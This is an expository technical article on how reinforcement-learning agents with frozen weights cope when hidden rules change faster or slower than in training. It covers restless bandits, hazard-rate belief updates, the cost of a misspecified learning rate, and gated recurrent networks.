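# Learned policies in environments that change faster or slower than in training

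## Hidden change, memory and frozen weights

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Some agents must act in environments whose rules change in ways they can't directly observe. They can learn to cope with these changes, but only from training examples in which the rules change at a certain pace. If the rules later change faster or slower, an agent that did well in training may do badly.

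A small gambling problem shows why. On each trial, an agent pulls one of two levers, A or B. The better lever pays one unit of reward with probability 0.75, the worse one with probability 0.25. During training, the levers swap payout probabilities without any signal with probability 0.01 per trial, or about once in 100 trials. After training, the agent is used on levers that swap about once in 10 trials.

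In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called levers, whose payoffs are unknown. If the payoffs change over time, the task is a restless bandit. An episode is one run of the task, say 1,000 trials. The hidden parameter is which lever is currently better, which the agent cannot observe and must infer. The hazard rate, $h$, is the probability that the hidden parameter changes at any given step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a lever.

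A policy without memory cannot solve this task. The levers look the same on every trial, so such a policy can only pull A with some fixed probability. Over the long run A is the better lever half the time, so the policy earns 0.5 per trial whatever that probability is. A player who always knew the better lever would earn 0.75. Remembering a single trial helps. The rule "repeat the last choice if it was rewarded, otherwise switch" earns about 0.62 per trial at the training rate and 0.60 at the faster one. A policy needs evidence from many trials to do better.

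*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains that a policy that looks only at the current state is enough when the agent faces one fixed task whose state it can see. When the identity of the task is hidden, the best policy has to depend on the history of actions and outcomes, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant in that history. The usual summary is a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden parameter.

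For the levers, the belief is a single number $p$, the probability that A is the better one. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, give the exact update for a hidden two-way switch of this kind. It has two stages. The first allows for a reversal that nobody saw:

$$p' = (1-h)\,p + h\,(1-p)$$

The second stage updates the odds using the new outcome. A payout on A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 3, and a miss on A divides them by 3. A payout on B divides these odds by 3, and a miss on B multiplies them by 3. With $h = 0$, the first stage does nothing and evidence accumulates without limit. With $h = 1/2$, the first stage erases all earlier evidence, so only the latest outcome counts.

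Between those extremes, a lower assumed hazard rate means that it takes more evidence to reverse the agent's belief. After a long unbroken run of payouts on A, an agent that assumes $h = 0.01$ levels off at 99.5% confidence, and it takes four misses in a row to bring that below 50%. An agent that assumes $h = 0.1$ levels off at about 95%, and two misses are enough. Waiting for four misses is right in the slow world but too slow in a world where the levers trade places every ten trials.

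### Two speeds of learning

A recurrent network can learn this update through training, without anyone programming it. Such a network feeds part of its activity back into itself at the next step, so it can retain information about the past, and training can shape what it retains. Meta-reinforcement learning applies this idea by training a recurrent network on many related tasks until its activity carries out a learning procedure of its own.

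Two kinds of learning then run at different speeds. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a general-purpose algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, over many tasks. Within a task, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts through changes in its activity. At every step it receives the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag showing whether the episode has ended. Its activity carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins.

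On bandits with fixed payoffs, the network of Duan and colleagues came close to algorithms designed for the task. With five levers and 100 pulls, it collected 78.7 units on average, against 78.3 for the Gittins index, a classical Bayesian method, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. The same network caught up when it learned by copying the Gittins choices, so the shortfall seems to have come from the slow algorithm that trained the weights, not from a limit on what the network's activity could store.

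In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) clearly separated slow learning in a network's weights from fast adaptation in its activity. They trained a small recurrent network of 48 units on 20,000 episodes of a two-lever bandit, each with new payoffs that held for 100 trials. Then they froze the weights by setting their learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes, so all further adaptation had to happen in the activity. The network still learned which lever was better in each episode, and it lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms. In another version, the network received its last action and the trial number but not the reward. Its performance dropped to chance because it had no information about outcomes to remember.

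Much of this work is now called in-context reinforcement learning, a term that also covers transformers that read a long record of past steps. The same constraint applies to them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys the field and describes the case where the world changes during that record as relatively little studied.

Why should slow training produce anything like a belief? Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give an answer for prediction. Each round of training draws a generator $\theta$, a random process that produces sequences, with probability $P(\theta)$. It then draws a sequence $\tau$ from that generator and scores the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to $\tau$. The predictor with the best average score is the mixture

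$$\pi^*(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

and predicting the next item from this mixture, given the items so far, amounts to updating a belief over generators by Bayes' rule. The network need not compute that rule explicitly. Its activity only has to track the quantities on which the rule depends. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked the idea on prediction and bandit tasks. Trained networks and Bayes-optimal agents behaved alike, and their computations had a similar structure, in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other.

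Ortega and colleagues assume that the true generator is one of those in training, and a new rate of change violates this assumption. In the lever task, every training sequence comes from a process with $h = 0.01$, so the mixture gives no weight to any other rate, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. An ideal agent of this kind will keep updating as if reversals were rare, however many quick reversals it sees.

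A run of 1,000 trials with a reversal every ten or so is possible under the training process but extremely unlikely, so training barely constrains how a real network behaves there. The network may still correctly apply the update it learned for the slow world, and lose reward only because that update assumes reversals are rare. Or, worse, its activity may drift into patterns that training never shaped, in which case the computation itself breaks down. Both failures reduce reward, so measuring reward alone can't distinguish them.

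A network with frozen weights can update its beliefs at different rates, at least when its training included different rates of change. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on restless bandits in which some episodes changed slowly and others quickly, without labeling which was which. With its weights frozen, the network had a higher effective learning rate (the size of a belief update divided by the prediction error that caused it) in the fast episodes.

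### Three meanings of a different rate

Papers use phrases like "faster change" for at least three different things.

In the lever example, the hidden parameter changes more often per step while everything else stays the same. A step can also be a whole episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) studies tasks whose hidden parameters stay fixed within an episode and change between episodes, as when a robot meets changing terrain or weather, or helps a person whose preferences gradually change. In these tasks, the agent needs a transition model, which describes how the hidden parameter changes from one episode to the next. It also matters whether the agent's memory is kept when the parameter changes. Run and Ding point out that a test that clears the history at each change measures how fast an agent can start again, not whether it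 can discount outdated evidence.

A second meaning is time rescaling, where every duration in the task stretches or shrinks by the same factor. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2024), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, use a virtual T-shaped maze. The agent waits through one of six intervals, three short and three long, and then turns left or right to report which group the interval came from. Doubling all six intervals preserves the ratios between them but doubles the number of steps each one lasts. Animals cope well with rescaling. In conditioning experiments, they need the same number of trials to learn when the gap between signal and reward and the gap between signals are stretched by the same factor.

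The mathematics of hidden switching shows how far apart these two meanings are. On average the world stays in one state for a time $1/h$. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) measures time in units of that stay, so that the switching rate becomes one. For an observer who watches a continuous noisy signal, *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (2019) reduces the problem to a single number,

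$$m = \frac{2\mu^2}{h\,\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the signal and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. Roughly, $m$ is the amount of evidence that arrives during one stay. Raise $h$ tenfold and leave the signal alone, and $m$ falls to a tenth: the problem is now harder for anyone, including an observer who knows the new rate. Speed up the evidence tenfold as well and $m$ does not move. That is the old problem on a faster clock, and an ideal observer who knew about the clock would lose nothing. A network whose activity fades over a fixed number of steps might still lose a good deal.

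The third meaning concerns agents that keep changing their weights in use. In *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) use "tempo" for both how fast the environment changes and how often the agent updates its policy. Their example is a robot that has ten seconds to practise reaching a moving box and needs one second for each policy update. If it interacts with the box every second, it predicts the box's position well but has time for only one update between attempts, so its policy may be poor. Interacting every three seconds gives it time for three updates and a nearly optimal policy for the position it predicts, but that prediction is less accurate. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) varies the environment's tempo by switching tasks more or less often while the agent is still learning. When tasks switched fastest, none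 of the paper's methods for tuning the learning process beat a baseline with fixed settings.

Frozen weights are never updated, so this third meaning, in which the environment changes faster than the updates, does not apply. Results from systems that keep updating their weights are useful for continual learning, but as Run and Ding argue, a system that succeeds only because it fine-tunes as it goes does not show whether an agent can adapt through its memory.

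An environment can become faster in the first sense just because the agent acts less often, which is easy to miss. Kilpatrick and colleagues write the hazard rate per step as $h \cdot \Delta t$, where $h$ is now a rate per second and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. Suppose the levers trade places about once every 100 seconds and the agent pulls once a second. The hazard rate per trial is 0.01. If the agent instead pulls once every ten seconds, perhaps to save computation, the hazard rate per trial rises to about 0.1 (strictly 0.09, since two reversals between pulls cancel out). This puts the agent in the fast world even though the levers behave as before.

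Shortening the interval between actions can also cause problems. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) considers agents that act 50 times a second instead of 10. Standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, got worse, although quicker reactions should in principle only help. This happened because the effect of any single action shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter. The result concerns agents in training, not frozen ones, but it is a good reason to report the length of a step along with any rate of change.

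### Telling change from noise

The levers change in jumps, with long stretches of no change and then a complete reversal. A hidden parameter can also drift, moving a little at every step, and the variance of those moves then measures the rate of change. Psychologists and neuroscientists call a high rate of either kind volatility. The two kinds overlap in practice. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, note that models built for drift still estimate higher volatility when reversals become frequent, and so raise their learning rates.

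Observation noise is randomness in what the agent sees while the hidden parameter stays the same. Even without a reversal, the better lever misses one time in four. A miss is therefore weak evidence of change, and an agent that treats every miss as a reversal will repeatedly abandon a good lever.

Piray and Daw set out the difference with the Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for a quantity that drifts under Gaussian noise. The filter moves its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of each prediction error:

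$$\alpha = \frac{w + v}{w + v + s}$$

Here $w$ is the current uncertainty, $v$ the variance of the drift and $s$ the variance of the noise. With the values from their simulations, $v = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the learning rate settles at 0.5. Tripling the drift variance raises it to 0.69, while tripling the noise variance instead lowers it to 0.33. Tripling both leaves it at 0.5, although the outcomes become far more erratic.

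An agent cannot set its learning rate by how surprising outcomes are, because drift and noise both make outcomes more variable. Drift makes consecutive outcomes more alike, since a value that has moved tends to stay near its new position, while noise makes them less alike. An agent that fails to allow for noise will mistake it for change and learn too fast, and one that mistakes change for noise will learn too slowly. Experiments with levers are poorly suited to separating the two. When a payoff is all or nothing, its average determines its variance, so an experimenter cannot increase the noise without also changing the average payoff.

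## What it costs to assume the wrong rate of change

When payoffs lie on a continuous scale, drift and noise can vary separately, and a short calculation gives the exact error added by learning at the wrong speed. Suppose a hidden value $x$ follows a random walk, changing at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance $q$. Each outcome equals $x$ plus noise of variance $r$. ($q$ and $r$ are the $v$ and $s$ of the Kalman filter above.) The agent keeps an estimate of $x$ and, after each outcome, moves it by a fixed fraction $a$ of the prediction error.

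Let $e_t$ be the gap between the hidden value and the estimate just before outcome $t$ arrives. The update removes a fraction $a$ of the gap but also lets in a fraction $a$ of the noise $n_t$. Then the hidden value takes its next step, $d_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-a)\,e_t - a\,n_t + d_t$$

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the process has settled, the gap has the same variance $E$ at every step. This gives $E = (1-a)^2E + a^2r + q$, and therefore

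$$E = \frac{a^2 r + q}{a(2-a)}$$

The part that contains $r$ is the cost of noise, and it grows with the learning rate. The part that contains $q$ is the cost of lagging behind the target, and it shrinks as the learning rate grows. Minimizing the sum leads to $ra^2 + qa - q = 0$, so the best learning rate is

$$a^* = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2r}$$

A Kalman filter with the correct $q$ and $r$ settles at this rate. *Gradient-based filtering under misspecification* (2025) recovers the same rate by minimizing an upper bound on the tracking error.

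Now set $r = 1$ and compare a slow world, $q = 0.01$, with a fast one, $q = 1$. The best learning rate is about 0.095 in the slow world and 0.618 in the fast one. The error $E$ for each combination is:

| | Learning rate 0.095 | Learning rate 0.618 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow world ($q = 0.01$) | 0.105 | 0.459 |
| Fast world ($q = 1$) | 5.57 | 1.62 |

Swapping the learning rates multiplies the error by about 4.4 in the slow world and 3.4 in the fast one. Noise accounts for 97% of the quick learner's error in the slow world, while lag accounts for 99% of the slow learner's error in the fast one.

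The two learners also behave differently. The quick learner closes 62% of any gap after one outcome, so in a slow world its estimate jumps with every lucky or unlucky draw. It overshoots and then corrects, which gives successive prediction errors a correlation of about −0.30. The slow learner needs about seven outcomes to close half a gap. In a fast world its estimate trails smoothly behind the target, so its errors keep the same sign many times in a row and successive errors have a correlation of about 0.75. At the best learning rate the correlation is zero, because the last error doesn't help predict the next one.

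Learning too slowly can also produce larger errors than learning too fast. An agent that copies the latest outcome ($a = 1$) has an error of $r + q$, but as $a$ approaches zero, the error grows without limit for any target that moves at all. *Bayesian Extensions of Kernel Least Mean Squares* (2013) similarly notes that, for a more flexible learner, shrinking the learning rate to zero removes the steady error if the target is still, but leaves the learner unable to track a drifting target.

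Drift in a constant direction is worse than a random walk. If the target moves one unit in the same direction at every step, the estimate ends up $1/a$ units behind. With $a = 0.095$, the squared lag is about 110, against 5.5 for a random walk with steps of the same typical size. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) proves a more general bound on total tracking error, in which the lag term also grows as one over the square of the learning rate. The bound also has terms for noise and for the error in the starting estimate. As in the simple formula, the learning rate that balances noise against lag is higher when the target moves more and lower when there is more noise.

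A wrong assumption about drift also makes the agent's estimate of its own accuracy wrong. A Kalman filter computes its uncertainty from the assumed $q$ and $r$ alone, regardless of how large its errors have been. A filter built for the slow world therefore computes an error variance of 0.105, which would be correct if the assumption were true. In the fast world, the true figure is 53 times larger. In a numerical example from *Adaptive Sequential Stochastic Optimization* (2016), giving a Kalman filter incorrect parameters raised its error from 0.018 to 0.094, about fivefold.

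An observer who sees only outcomes would underestimate the harm from a wrong learning rate, because noise in the outcomes adds $r$ to every squared prediction error. In the slow world, the wrong learning rate more than quadruples the error about the hidden value but raises the error in predicting outcomes by only 32%, from 1.11 to 1.46. In the fast world, the error in predicting outcomes rises 2.5-fold.

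### Jumps and the ceiling on belief

For a hidden parameter that jumps between two values, the learning rate cannot stay fixed even when the hazard rate does. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, write the ideal update in terms of log-odds. Let $L$ be the logarithm of the odds in favor of one value over the other, and let $\mathrm{LLR}_n$ be the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation, which measures how strongly it favors that value. Then

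$$L_n = \psi(L_{n-1}, h) + \mathrm{LLR}_n$$

$$\psi(L, h) = L + \log\!\left(\frac{1-h}{h} + e^{-L}\right) - \log\!\left(\frac{1-h}{h} + e^{L}\right)$$

This is the two-stage update from the lever task in another form, with $\psi$ as the first stage.

When the agent is unsure, $\psi$ is close to $(1-2h)L$, so the belief leaks a little at every step, faster if the assumed hazard rate is higher. When the agent is nearly certain, $\psi$ flattens out at a ceiling of

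$$\log\frac{1-h}{h}$$

The belief an agent carries into the next step cannot exceed 4.60 when $h = 0.01$ or 1.39 when $h = 0.2$, however much evidence the agent has accumulated.

Suppose each step brings a cue that points to the true value 80% of the time. Each cue then multiplies or divides the odds by four, which shifts the log-odds by $\log 4$, or 1.39. After a long run of cues that all agree, an agent that assumes $h = 0.01$ is 99.7% confident. Before each new cue, the agent allows for an unseen change, which at this point lowers its odds to 74 to 1. One contrary cue cuts them to about 19 to 1, and a second to 3.9 to 1. A third cuts them to 0.94 to 1, so the agent just barely changes its mind, with 48.5% confidence in its old view.

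An agent that assumes $h = 0.2$ levels off at 92.5% confidence, which falls to 75.5% before the next cue arrives. A contrary cue then lowers it to 43.5%. At this hazard rate, the ceiling on the weight of past evidence equals the weight of a single cue, so past evidence can never outweigh the latest cue. The agent's memory still affects its confidence, but the agent always chooses whatever the last cue pointed to.

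It is therefore right 80% of the time in any world with these cues, however fast that world changes. The cautious agent's accuracy does depend on the rate of change. This agent behaves much like a simple rule that keeps a running tally of cues for and against, caps the tally at three in either direction, and follows the latest cue when the tally is zero. The rule's calculated long-run accuracy is about 95% when $h = 0.01$ and 71% when $h = 0.2$. In this example, wrongly expecting fast change lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points, mostly during stable stretches. Wrongly expecting slow change lowers it by about 9, mostly just after reversals.

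Glaze and colleagues saw the same trade-off in people. Their 48 participants judged which of two triangles on a screen had produced each of a series of stars. The source switched between the triangles at a hazard rate that varied between blocks of trials. When the evidence was weak, participants were right just after a switch 74% of the time in the most changeable blocks and 50% in the most stable ones. On weak-evidence trials without a switch, they were right 57% of the time in the most changeable blocks and 81% in the most stable ones. When a star gave strong evidence, accuracy barely differed between blocks.

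The strength of the evidence also matters in theory. *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* measures how sharply accuracy falls as the assumed hazard rate moves away from the true one, and the fall is steepest when $m$, roughly the evidence that arrives between changes, is about 5. Whatever rate they assume, observers perform near chance with much less evidence and are nearly always right with much more. A test at only one level of difficulty could easily miss a wrong assumption.

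The cost of assuming the wrong rate of change also depends on how an agent discounts old evidence. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues, 2019) studies a task in which listeners hear clicks in both ears and must say which side currently has the higher click rate. It compares the ideal update with a simpler one in which belief leaks away at a constant proportional rate. The simpler update came close to ideal accuracy, but only when its leak was tuned to both the hazard rate and the click rates. Its accuracy also fell faster than the ideal update's when the leak was wrong, especially at intermediate difficulty. An agent can therefore nearly match the ideal at the training rate and still lose more accuracy than an ideal agent with the same wrong assumption.

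Even rules that make one of the two extreme assumptions about change can do reasonably well. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* compared people on a similar task with two noise-free rules. About 77% of participants beat the rule for $h = 0$, which adds up all the evidence, and 88% beat the rule for $h = 0.5$, which follows only the last sample. In each comparison, the remaining participants did no better than the rule.

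### The loss in prediction

Drift and two-way jumps are special cases. A general result for prediction covers any kind of change, if the error is measured by log loss. The log loss on an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a predictor that loses 2.3 nats more than another gave the outcomes about a tenth of the probability that the other did.

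Let $P$ be the process that generated the training sequences and $T$ the process at test. A predictor that is optimal for training gives each sequence $x$ the probability $P(x)$. A predictor built for the test process would give it $T(x)$. On sequences drawn from $T$, the average difference between their losses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\!\left[\log\frac{T(x)}{P(x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, P)$$

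which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the training process from the test process. It is zero only if the two processes are identical. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, use this identity to explain why training leads to the Bayesian mixture described earlier, and they also test trained networks on sequences with unfamiliar patterns of switching.

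The divergence between the true and predicted distributions over a whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given the earlier steps. If the rate of change assumed in training keeps making forecasts slightly wrong, the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. More data does not help because the predictor never revises its assumed rate.

Suppose a predictor sees each reversal as it happens and must forecast only whether the next step will bring one. It assumes a hazard rate of 0.01, but the true rate is 0.1. On each reversal, its log loss is 2.3 nats higher than that of a predictor with the right rate, because it gave the event a tenth of the correct probability. On every other step its loss is 0.095 nats lower, because it gave a higher probability to no reversal. On average, the wrong rate adds 0.144 nats per step, or about 144 over 1,000 steps.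 Assuming 0.1 when the true rate is 0.01 adds about half as much, 71 nats over 1,000 steps.

Losses are smaller when payouts are noisy, because the outcomes give less information about when the reversals happened and the two predictors' predictions differ less. Noise also limits the loss from assuming that change is impossible. A predictor that makes this assumption and observes only lever payouts still gives every outcome a probability of at least 0.25, so it loses at most 1.39 nats on any trial. If it could observe reversals directly, its loss at the first one would be infinite, because it had given that reversal zero probability.

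Do these averages hide much better or worse results on particular sequences? Monteleoni and Jaakkola, in *Online Learning of Non-stationary Sequences*, give a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the data arose. They study an algorithm that combines the forecasts of several "experts" and assumes that the best expert changes at a rate $\alpha$. With two experts, one that treats lever A as better and one that treats B as better, this is the hazard-rate update. On any sequence of length $n$, the extra log loss compared with the best rate in hindsight, $\alpha^*$, is at most

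$$(n-1)\,D(\alpha^* \,\|\, \alpha)$$

where $D$ is the divergence between two coin flips that come up "change" with these probabilities. They also show that on some sequences a wrong rate must incur a loss proportional to $n$, so the linear growth is real and not a weakness of the proof.

Their practical example is a wireless device that saves power by sleeping between checks for incoming data. Each expert recommends a different sleeping time. On a four-hour record of real network traffic, the best switching rate $\alpha$ was extremely low, and for most settings of $\alpha$ the device would have done better to assume that the best expert never changed. A learner that allows for too much change can therefore do worse than one that allows for none.

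Spreading the bets over several rates avoids most of this loss. Suppose that a predictor $M$ averages the predictions of several component predictors, each with its own assumed rate and a prior weight $w_j$. The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence is at least the contribution of a single component:

$$M(x) = \sum_j w_j P_j(x) \;\ge\; w_j P_j(x)$$

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture loses at most $\log(1/w_j)$ more than component $j$. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) give this argument in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* and build on it to handle cases where the best expert changes over time. For ten equally weighted rates, the bound is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, for the whole sequence, however long. By comparison, the wrong fixed rate above lost 144 nats in 1,000 steps.

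The bound compares the mixture only with its own components. If the true rate is 0.1 and the nearest component assumes 0.05, that component still loses about 21 nats per 1,000 steps when reversals are visible. The mixture may lose slightly more than that or do better than any single component, but the bound does not rule out a loss that grows steadily. A network trained on several rates has some of this protection if it has learned to act as a mixture. Training on one rate provides none, although there are ways to infer the rate from experience.

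### Why reward is different

Log loss penalizes every error in a probability, while reward depends only on what the agent does. With 80% reliable cues, agents that assume hazard rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 make different forecasts but identical choices, so they get the same reward. But a small error in belief can also lead to a large loss of reward if it makes the agent choose a bad option instead of a good one.

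Some changes in the environment don't matter for reward. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) bounds the reward an agent loses in terms of how often the best action switches. If the best action seldom changes, the loss can be low even when other features of the environment change erratically. A test that doubles the hazard rate of some hidden detail may therefore be much easier than it sounds.

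The loss can be small, as simulations of foraging fish show. In *Flexible learning in complex worlds*, Leimar, Quiñones and Bshary (2023) modeled cleaner fish, which eat parasites and mucus off other fish, called clients, and must learn which clients are worth choosing. After 1,000 trials with two kinds of client, the simulated fish met four or ten kinds. Learners with constant learning rates lost only a small share of the available reward after the transition, though learners with adjustable rates did better. The environment changed only once in these simulations, so learners had plenty of time to recover. With repeated reversals, only the learners with adjustable rates improved each time.

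The mixture bound compares predictors on the same sequence. When actions determine what an agent observes, two agents with different beliefs may choose different actions and then see different outcomes, leaving no common sequence on which to compare them.

A variation on the levers shows what can go wrong. Lever A now always pays with probability 0.45. Lever B alternates between 0.75 and 0.25 with hazard rate $h$, independently of A. The agent always pulls the lever with the higher expected payoff. Suppose that it has just become certain that B is in its bad state. It switches to A, and from then on it learns nothing about B. Only its assumed hazard rate can bring it back. After $n$ trials, its probability that B is good again is

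$$\frac{1 - (1-2h)^n}{2}$$

and it returns to B when this reaches 0.4, the point at which B's expected payoff equals A's. An agent that assumes $h = 0.1$ tries B again after 8 trials. An agent that assumes $h = 0.01$ waits for 80, and one that assumes $h = 0$ never returns.

If the true hazard rate is 0.1, B typically becomes good again about ten trials after it turns bad, and an agent that waits 80 trials loses 0.30 of expected reward on each trial of the wait when B is good. Its log loss doesn't reflect this, because it forecasts A's payouts perfectly throughout the wait. An agent that used a mixture over rates would return to B sooner if the mixture included fast rates, but it could never learn from pulling A which rate was right. The assumed rate of change determines both how much weight the agent gives old evidence and how often it checks options it has abandoned.

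Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove an extreme version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns some initial probability to every computable environment and chooses actions to maximize expected reward. A poor prior adds only a constant number of errors for the corresponding predictor on deterministic sequences, but the agent has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that puts heavy weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. While the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so no evidence can lower its weight. The agent never departs as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small minimum, even if another policy would earn far more.

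The agent's prior gives the true environment some weight, so the mixture bound applies to what it observes, and it learns to predict the results of its own actions. It still acts badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can ease the problem, for instance through Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current belief and acts as if it were true. In a restless task, the agent would have to keep exploring indefinitely, because what it learned about an option goes out of date.

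There is a guarantee for reward when the assumption is only slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling under a correct prior and a wrong one. Over $H$ steps, the difference in expected total reward is at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of any two options. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. The number of steps enters squared because a wrong prior can change the action at any of the $H$ steps, and one different action can affect everything that the agent sees and does afterwards. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in the worst case no bound with a slower rate of growth is possible, and they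 extend the result to problems with hidden states.

With $H = 100$ and $B = 1$, a distance of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 20 units out of a possible 100. Processes with different hazard rates are much further apart. In 100 trials, the chance of four or fewer reversals is 99.7% at $h = 0.01$ and 2.5% at $h = 0.1$, so the distance between the two processes is at least 0.97. At that distance, the bound is far greater than the total reward available, so it is uninformative. The reward lost under a tenfold change in the hazard rate depends on the task and on which options the agent keeps trying.

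## How recurrent networks store a rate of change

An ideal agent stores its assumed rate of change as a single number, $h$ or $q$, that a programmer can read and alter. A trained network has no such number; its weights jointly determine how quickly old evidence fades, and training adjusts them all together to improve predictions or rewards.

The two-lever task shows what those weights have to reproduce. Write the belief as $b = 2p - 1$, which runs from −1 when the agent is certain of B to 1 when it is certain of A. The allowance for an unseen reversal then becomes a simple multiplication:

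$$b' = (1-2h)\,b$$

Before each new outcome, an agent that assumes $h = 0.01$ keeps 98% of its belief, and one that assumes $h = 0.1$ keeps 80%. Without new evidence, the belief would halve in about 34 trials in the first case and 3 in the second. A recurrent network can do the same if some pattern in its activity is multiplied by 0.98 or 0.8 at every step. The strength of the network's feedback connections sets this factor, so the rate of forgetting is fixed once the weights are frozen.

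This is enough when the payout probabilities only swap between two known values. If they can jump to any value between 0 and 1, the agent also has to track the uncertainty of its current estimate and give new outcomes more weight when that uncertainty is high. Networks with fixed feedback are poorly suited to this, but gated networks can do it with few units.

### Gates as learning rates

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal, and the network computes it afresh at every step. Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, studied small networks built from gated recurrent units, or GRUs, which have two gates each. Let $u_t$ be the activity of one unit after step $t$, and let the next observation be a 0 or a 1. The unit then updates as follows:

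1. It computes a reset gate, $r$, from a weighted sum of the new observation and the activities of all the units. The function $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1.
2. It computes an update gate, $z$, in the same way but with different weights.
3. It forms a candidate value, $c$, by passing another weighted sum through the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. The reset gate multiplies the part of this sum that comes from earlier activity, so when $r$ is near 0 the candidate depends almost entirely on the new observation.
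4. It mixes its old activity with the candidate:

$$u_{t+1} = z\,u_t + (1-z)\,c$$

Rearranging the last step gives

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + (1-z)(c - u_t)$$

This has the same form as the rule that moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of each prediction error, with $1-z$ as the learning rate. (Some papers swap $z$ and $1-z$.)

If $z$ were constant, the unit would keep a running average with a memory of roughly $1/(1-z)$ steps. A gate's bias is a constant that training adjusts along with the weights, and it determines the gate's value when the other inputs are zero. The best learning rate for the slow random walk considered earlier, 0.095, corresponds to a bias of 2.25, and the best one for the fast random walk, 0.618, corresponds to a bias of −0.48.

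The other inputs let the learning rate vary around its usual value, but only so far. A unit's activity starts at 0 and always stays between −1 and 1, so each connection can shift the gate's input by no more than the size of its weight. Suppose a gate with a bias of 2.25 has one other input, with a weight of −2, from a unit whose activity rises from 0 towards 1 as recent outcomes become more surprising. In calm periods the learning rate is 0.095, and at maximum surprise it is 0.44. To reach 0.618, the other unit would need an activity of 1.37, which is impossible. The frozen weights therefore fix both the usual learning rate and its limits. (Variable gates also help when all durations in a task stretch.)

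A network needs more than one unit to measure surprise. An observation is surprising when the network gave it a low probability. A gate adds up its inputs, so one that receives only the latest observation and a single estimate of the chance of a 1 can't raise the learning rate after both a surprising 0 and a surprising 1. If a higher estimate raises the learning rate after a 0, the same connection also raises it after a 1, even though that estimate makes a 1 less surprising. Several units that respond to different surprises and influence one another can solve this problem.

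No single gate is the learning rate of the whole network, because the output combines many units, so researchers measure an effective learning rate from the predictions. The term "effective learning rate" also has another meaning in research on gates. Livi (2025) shows that gates also affect how strongly training changes the weights in response to events at different delays, an effect that ends when the weights are frozen.

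### Near-optimal prediction with eleven units

Foucault and Meyniel generated sequences of 380 observations, each a 0 or a 1. At each step, the hidden probability of a 1 had a 1 in 75 chance of jumping to a new value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so a typical sequence contained about five changes. After each observation, the network estimated the probability that the next one would be a 1. They trained the networks on 3,200 sequences to minimize log loss, then froze the weights and tested the networks on 1,000 new sequences from the same process.

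They compared the networks with a Bayesian predictor that knew the process, including the 1 in 75 chance. GRU networks with 11 units averaged 99% on a scale where always predicting 0.5 scores 0% and the Bayesian predictor scores 100%. Genewein and colleagues note that exact, tractable Bayesian predictors exist only for certain distributions of switching points.

A rule that kept gradually fading counts of 0s and 1s fell five times further short of the optimum. A rule with a constant learning rate, tuned on the same training data, fell about ten times further short, so it still scored roughly 90%. A high score on this task is therefore only weak evidence that a learner adjusts its learning rate.

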